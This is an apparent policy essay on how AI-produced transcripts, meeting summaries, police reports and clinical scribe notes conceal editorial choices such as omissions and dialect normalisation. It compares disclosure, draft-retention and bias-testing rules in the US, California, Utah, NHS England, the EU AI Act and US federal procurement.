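Developers have commercial reasons to limit interruptions. According to its release notes, OpenAI updated its GPT-5.3 Instant model twice in March 2026. The first update, based on user feedback, was partly meant to cut unnecessary caveats, and the second was meant to reduce phrases such as "If you want…". A model trained to avoid caveats might also drop a line about a missing safety concern, even though that line is more useful than those phrases.

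Stating the rule is probably the best default for a summary that other people will read. It is quicker than asking a question, and it gives the manager a reason to look at the transcript if he cares about the pay dispute. The model should ask first when the summary could affect somebody's job or legal position and its purpose is unclear, for example if the manager might put it in Jordan's personnel file. The model doesn't need to do either when people summarize their own notes for their own use, since they know what the notes contain.

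The statement should be in the summary itself, so that it is more likely to be included when the manager forwards it. He could also send Jordan the draft before anyone else and ask her whether it describes the gate correctly.

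## Disclosure, checking and legal duties for machine-made records

A one-line statement in a summary can tell a manager what the model left out. A full record of a meeting involves more choices than that, and a short notice at the top could disclose most of them. Here is an invented notice for the warehouse meeting at which Jordan objected to working nights:

- *Transcript:* Clean. We removed fillers, repeated words and false starts, kept self-corrections, and marked silences longer than three seconds.
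- *Dialect:* The transcript keeps every speaker's grammar, in standard spelling. The summary uses standard English except in quotations.
- *Selection:* The summary covers decisions, safety concerns and objections, whoever raised them. It leaves out 11 minutes about pay.
- *Sources:* Each sentence of the summary links to the part of the recording behind it. We delete the recording after 60 days. Anyone who spoke can send corrections until then.

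### What the notice tells a reader

From the transcript line, the manager learns that people may have hesitated more than the page shows, but not where. If Jordan paused for two seconds and said "um" before refusing nights, the manager will read a flat refusal. The line takes seconds to write, but making it true can be expensive because the vendor might first have to retrain its recognizer with mode tags. A buyer would also want the recognizer's error rate under the stated convention, which a labelled WER-Range would include.

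The manager learns from the dialect line that "That back gate don't be locked" is how Jordan spoke, not a typing mistake. He could still take "don't be" for a clumsy "isn't", as Judge Moore wrote down "finna" but misread its tense. A gloss such as "[usually isn't locked]" would prevent this, but someone who knows the dialect has to write or check it. The dialect line should cover all the speakers, as it does here, because a note about Jordan alone would single her out.

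The manager probably learns the most from the selection rule. Anyone reading smooth sentences might guess that somebody had tidied them, but he had no way to guess that his staff spent 11 minutes on pay. Now he can ask about it, though he still can't see how the software applied the rule. If a colleague pointed out that the last bus leaves before the shift ends, that could count as a safety concern, an objection or a grumble, and the software will have picked one without noting the choice. The main difficulty with disclosing the rule is political, because the company has to settle on one and print it where staff can argue with it.

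### Links from the summary to the recording

Links to the recording make a summary quicker to check. Suppose this one has 12 sentences, each linked to about 20 seconds of sound. The manager can check them all in four minutes instead of listening for an hour. The link beside the sentence about the gate also lets him hear Jordan's own words and any hesitation the clean transcript dropped.

Some summary sentences can't be traced to a single short passage. "The team backed a night shift" rests on what eight people said over an hour, and a link to one supporter's remark would make the claim look better founded than it is. The software may also link to a passage that mentions the gate but doesn't support the summary's claim about it. A reader who sees the link but doesn't follow it may then trust the sentence too much.

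If the summary omits a remark, no summary sentence links to it. The software could reveal these gaps by shading the parts of the transcript that have no link. If the linked passages cover four minutes of an hour-long meeting, it can shade the other 56, so that people can see whether the summary used what they said. Most of the shaded text will be repetition and small talk, and the manager probably won't read it, but Jordan might, because she knows what she is looking for.

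Few ordinary readers would probably follow the links, since even Consult's reviewers and some social workers spent little time on their checks. Researchers could measure the benefit by planting errors and omissions in meeting records, giving different groups of readers a notice, links, both or neither, and counting how many problems each group finds. Links would probably help more with finding errors, and the selection rule more with finding omissions.

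### Letting speakers correct the record

Jordan can tell without a link that "refused to take part" is an unfair account of her own remark. The Margaret Walker Center relies on this kind of knowledge when it sends narrators their draft transcripts, and many of the carers surveyed by Meers and colleagues wanted the same for people having their care assessed.

In Britain, patients already have a similar legal right. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* explains how data-protection law applies to AI scribes. A patient can ask for copies of any recording, transcript or summary that the clinic still holds, and the clinic must be able to supply them within a month. The patient can also ask the clinic to correct inaccurate or incomplete data. Including incomplete data is useful because many silent choices are omissions from an otherwise accurate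 note. A clinic could reply that every summary is incomplete, and it isn't clear who would win.

NHS England lets a clinic delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has signed off the summary. A request for the data stops the deletion, but few patients will make one before they have seen the summary. A patient who gets a letter a week later and thinks it understates her pain can dispute it, but the recording and transcript may already be gone. Clinics could fix this by keeping the recording for, say, two weeks after the patient gets the letter.

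Speakers may also want to change an accurate record. The driver in Axon's sample police report would presumably like to withdraw his acknowledgement of speeding, even if he did make it at the roadside. NHS England's approach to recordings would help. If a clinic keeps a recording that contains a mistake, staff don't have to edit it, but they must make sure that the patient's records show that the information is wrong. A meeting record could likewise print Jordan's correction beside the original sentence, with the link, so that readers can compare them.

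### Existing rules

The invented notice goes further than current rules require. The table compares six sets of rules on four points.

| Rules | Disclose AI use | Keep the source or draft | Test for group differences | Disclose the convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US television captions | No | No | No | The regulation sets it |
| California police reports | Yes, and name the program | First draft | No | No |
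| Utah police reports | Yes | No | No | No |
| NHS England guidance on AI scribes | Yes, to the patient | No | Buyers should check accents | Buyers can ask |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In some cases | No | No | No |
| US federal purchases of LLMs | No | No | Agencies can ask for political bias tests | Agencies can ask for instructions |

### Television captions

The Federal Communications Commission (2014), which regulates American broadcasting, adopted "non-quantitative" quality standards for television captions. These set a convention but no minimum score. *Closed captioning of televised video programming*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires captions to match the spoken words in the order people said them, without paraphrasing unless time is short. Captions must also use "correct tense" and reproduce any deliberate slang or grammatical errors in the dialogue.

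These requirements don't fit dialect well. If a character in a drama says "He be late", the captions should keep those words even if the captioner thinks they are ungrammatical, because a scriptwriter chose them. If a bystander says the same thing on the local news, the duty to match her words also favours "be". Habitual "be" is correct in AAE, so she isn't making an error, deliberate or accidental. But a captioner who knows only standard English might think "correct tense" requires "is", and might read the exception for deliberate errors as permission to correct all others.

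The regulation is better read as keeping "be", since its general aim is to give deaf viewers the same content as hearing viewers. But it doesn't mention dialect, and adding a sentence about dialect would remove the ambiguity.

Companies can also comply with the regulation by adopting its best practices. For live programmes, these define accuracy as the share of words that are correct, so a 7,000-word programme with 70 errors is 99% accurate. Companies that caption recorded programmes should caption verbatim and choose a style manual, though they don't have to publish it.

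Canada's regulator, the CRTC, chose a number instead. Its first mandatory standards for English captions, set in 2012, specified 95% verbatim accuracy.

A single accuracy percentage can hide a large gap between speakers. Suppose speakers of standard English say 6,500 of the 7,000 words in a programme, and the captioner gets 1% of them wrong, making 65 errors. A guest who speaks AAE says the other 500 words, and the captioner gets 17% of those wrong, the rate at which Philadelphia's court reporters erred on their difficult test sentences. That adds 85 errors. The programme is still 97.9% accurate, well above 95%, although more than half of the errors are in the guest's words.

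Viewers can complain about bad captions to the broadcaster or the commission, but the regulation gives them no right to sue.

### Police reports in California and Utah

California now requires much of what was missing when police departments first used Draft One. SB 524, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires a report written with AI to name each program used and state prominently, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify that the facts are true. The department must keep the first draft as long as it keeps the report, along with a log of who used the software and which footage it drew on.

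Keeping the draft does much to solve the unsaved-draft problem. In a California Senate press release, Kate Chatfield, who directs the state's public defenders' association, argued that too often "police narratives become the default truth."

The law has some gaps. It defines a first draft as one "produced solely by artificial intelligence", but officers can add details before Draft One writes anything. A department could argue that a draft based partly on those details doesn't count as a first draft, though that reading would defeat much of the law's purpose. The law also doesn't require the department to keep the details the officer added.

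The law also specifies that a draft is not an officer's statement. This protects officers from having to answer for a machine's mistakes. It may also make it harder for a lawyer to present the draft as the officer's earlier account.

Utah's law, which took effect in May 2025, is simpler. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a disclaimer and requires the author to certify that they have reviewed the record for accuracy. It covers other law enforcement records as well as police reports, but it doesn't require the department to name the program or keep the draft.

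The officer's signature that each state requires does not cover omissions, so an officer could truthfully sign a report that includes a driver's acknowledgement but leaves out his statement that he hadn't known the speed limit. Neither law requires anyone to test whether the software treats groups of people differently, although California lets vendors use police data to reduce bias. Neither law gives the person described in the report a chance to comment on it.

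A later Utah bill came closer to making departments disclose a convention. The Utah Legislature's proposal would have required each department's policy to state which of the software's oversight settings were mandatory, which the department didn't use, and which it let employees turn off. That would have shown, for example, whether a department made its officers edit a minimum share of each draft. According to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), the state senate passed the bill 28 to 0 in February 2026, but the House returned it in March without passing it.

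### AI scribes in England

NHS England wants clinicians to tell patients at the start of an appointment that they are using an AI scribe, which patients can refuse. NHS England also considers it good practice to end a letter with a line saying that a scribe helped write it and that the professional responsible for its content has reviewed it. Its sample wording doesn't mention what the scribe leaves out.

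Hospitals and surgeries can find out more. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* suggests questions for buyers, including whether the software cuts long silences, whether it can handle dialects and aphasia, whether clinicians can correct the transcript, and whether summaries reuse the transcript's words or combine information into new wording. The answers would cover much of the transcript and dialect lines in the invented notice. A clinic could print them in its privacy notice, but the guidance doesn't recommend this.

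The guidance also tells buyers to confirm that a product works well for people with different accents, and warns that speech disorders and English as a second language can reduce accuracy. Of the six sets of rules, this one has the clearest instruction to check for differences between groups of speakers, but it doesn't specify a test or a maximum gap between groups. It also covers only speech recognition, so a buyer could follow it carefully and never find out that summaries describe women's needs differently from men's.

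In July 2026, Britain's medical-device regulator, the MHRA, decided that an AI scribe is a medical device if it suggests diagnoses, but not if it only transcribes or summarizes a conversation for a clinician to review (*Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, 2026). The classification depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, which the regulator judges partly from advertising. If two companies sell identical summarizers and only one claims that its product "guides diagnosis", only that company is selling a medical device.

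The Royal College of Physicians objects in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that summarizers already make judgments that affect care, by "determining what is important enough to include". The regulator treats a summary as paperwork on the grounds that it adds nothing to what the patient and doctor said. The physicians see it as closer to advice, because a doctor who reads that a patient is taking her tablets, but not that she worries about them, may treat her differently.

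The physicians describe what a summarizer does more accurately, but classifying scribes as medical devices might not have helped much. The NHS had previously required scribes on its supplier list to have Class I registration, the lowest level, and British rules require outside certification only from Class IIa upwards. A Class I scribe could have kept omitting patients' worries without any outside body checking for it.

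The decision leaves clinicians with most of the checking. Doctors and patient advocates quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* complain that nobody has trained doctors to assess these products. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent to hospital boards on the day of the decision, tells them to keep monitoring the software and to consider the risk that staff will trust it too readily. It also tells them to secure contracts that let them check performance, including when the vendor updates the model. A board could use those contracts to require a swap test like Rickman's after each update, which would be much more useful than asking doctors to notice the same bias in individual notes.

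### The European Union's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output as artificial in a form that software can detect. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list the exceptions, including one for systems that help with standard editing or that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning.

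To decide whether that exception applies, a company has to take a position on dialect. In AAE, "he be late" means he is habitually late, so software that changes it to "he is late" turns a claim about a habit into a claim about today. People who think the original is a mistake will call this standard editing, so they are the most likely both to change the meaning by accident and to believe they are exempt. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, a law firm's summary, the guidelines also exempt short outputs such as captions, as well as AI translations.

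A mark that only software can detect doesn't inform readers directly. The Act requires a visible disclosure for AI text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper could therefore print an AI summary of a debate without mentioning AI, once an editor has approved it. The exemption makes sense for fake news, because an editor is accountable for the text. It is less helpful for hidden choices, since the editor may approve the summary without comparing it with the debate.

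Care records and meeting minutes usually aren't published to inform the public, so this duty wouldn't normally apply to them. Article 50 also exempts some systems that the law authorizes for investigating crimes.

### Federal purchases in the United States

Federal agencies use LLMs for many tasks, including summarizing reports, according to Lawfare. Since December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) has required agencies to write the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality into new contracts for LLMs. The Department of Energy (2026) added the requirements to its purchasing rules in May. They expire after two years unless the office extends them.

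The neutrality principle includes a disclosure rule. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". A vendor could therefore sell a summarizer that favours one side if the user can easily find out that it does. This is a sensible way to treat slant and resembles the selection line in the invented notice.

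The word "intentionally" limits the principle considerably. If a summarizer pulls every article towards the centre or drops minority objections because of its training, nobody has built that judgment into it on purpose. An agency that discovered either problem might have a better case under the truth-seeking principle, which calls for accuracy and objectivity.

Agencies must request a few documents from every vendor, such as the acceptable use policy and a description of the model. They may also ask for others, such as the model's standing instructions, bias test results, and features that make the model cite its sources. A summarizer's vendor would normally put the rule for selecting content in the standing instructions, so a federal agency could ask to read the kind of text that Axon doesn't share with local police. The memo gives no such right to the person whose complaint the agency summarizes.

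The memo's example of a bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics, which wouldn't reveal what a model leaves out of a report.

### Unread notices, official conventions and stored recordings

Many people ignore notices, and a person who reads one may not be able to act on it. The MHRA calls warnings "the lowest level of risk reduction" and tells manufacturers to design risks out first. Knowing about a convention may not cancel its effect. Jaffe and Walton's readers knew they were reading a transcript and still judged speakers by the spelling.

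A notice can still be worth having if only one reader uses it. A police report may have three serious readers: a supervisor, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The lawyer has a professional reason to look for problems, and a specific notice gives her a place to start. California's sentence helps her less because it is the same whether the software wrote the whole report or a single paragraph. After 50 reports she will have stopped noticing it. A line that changes from one record to the next, such as "leaves out 11 minutes about pay", is harder to ignore. Jordan can also use it to hold the company accountable if the summary breaks its own rule.

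Another worry is that rules about conventions will make one of them official. The caption regulation does this openly, and with good reason, since viewers don't want to read a notice before every television programme. A similar rule for all records would be risky. If a government declared that public records should be clean and in standard English, a clerk who kept a witness's grammar would be breaking the rule, and the witness would have no say in how her speech was recorded.

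Governments can avoid this by requiring organizations to name their convention without telling them which to use. But the names need definitions. The "clean" transcripts that Choi and colleagues commissioned had standardized grammar, while the "clean" transcript in the invented notice keeps the speaker's grammar. Someone would have to write a list of terms, and a practice missing from it, such as marking the long silences that carry meaning in Wadeye, might start to look like a mistake. Organizations should therefore be free to describe their practice in their own words, as the notice does with silences.

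Privacy is the most serious objection to keeping recordings. A recorded appointment may cover a patient's marriage, her drinking and her sister's illness, most of which never goes into the note. Anyone who steals the recording, or obtains it through a court, gets all of it. This is a good reason for NHS England to let clinics delete recordings after sign-off.

Keeping the whole recording for a short, fixed period is better than keeping only the passages that the summary links to, as long as the people who spoke get the summary early enough to check it against the recording. In the warehouse example, keeping only the linked passages would mean storing four minutes instead of 60. The manager could still check every sentence in the summary, but the evidence of what it left out would be destroyed, and omissions are harder to check.

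Keeping the software's draft is cheaper and exposes less than keeping the recording, because the draft is only a page or so of text. Police usually have the footage anyway. A clinic could keep the draft after deleting the audio, and an auditor could then see what clinicians tend to add or remove. But drafts contain mistakes that people have since corrected. If a council had kept the draft that wrongly described a client as suicidal, the claim would still be on file. Organizations therefore need to store drafts separately from the record, label them clearly and set a date for deleting them.
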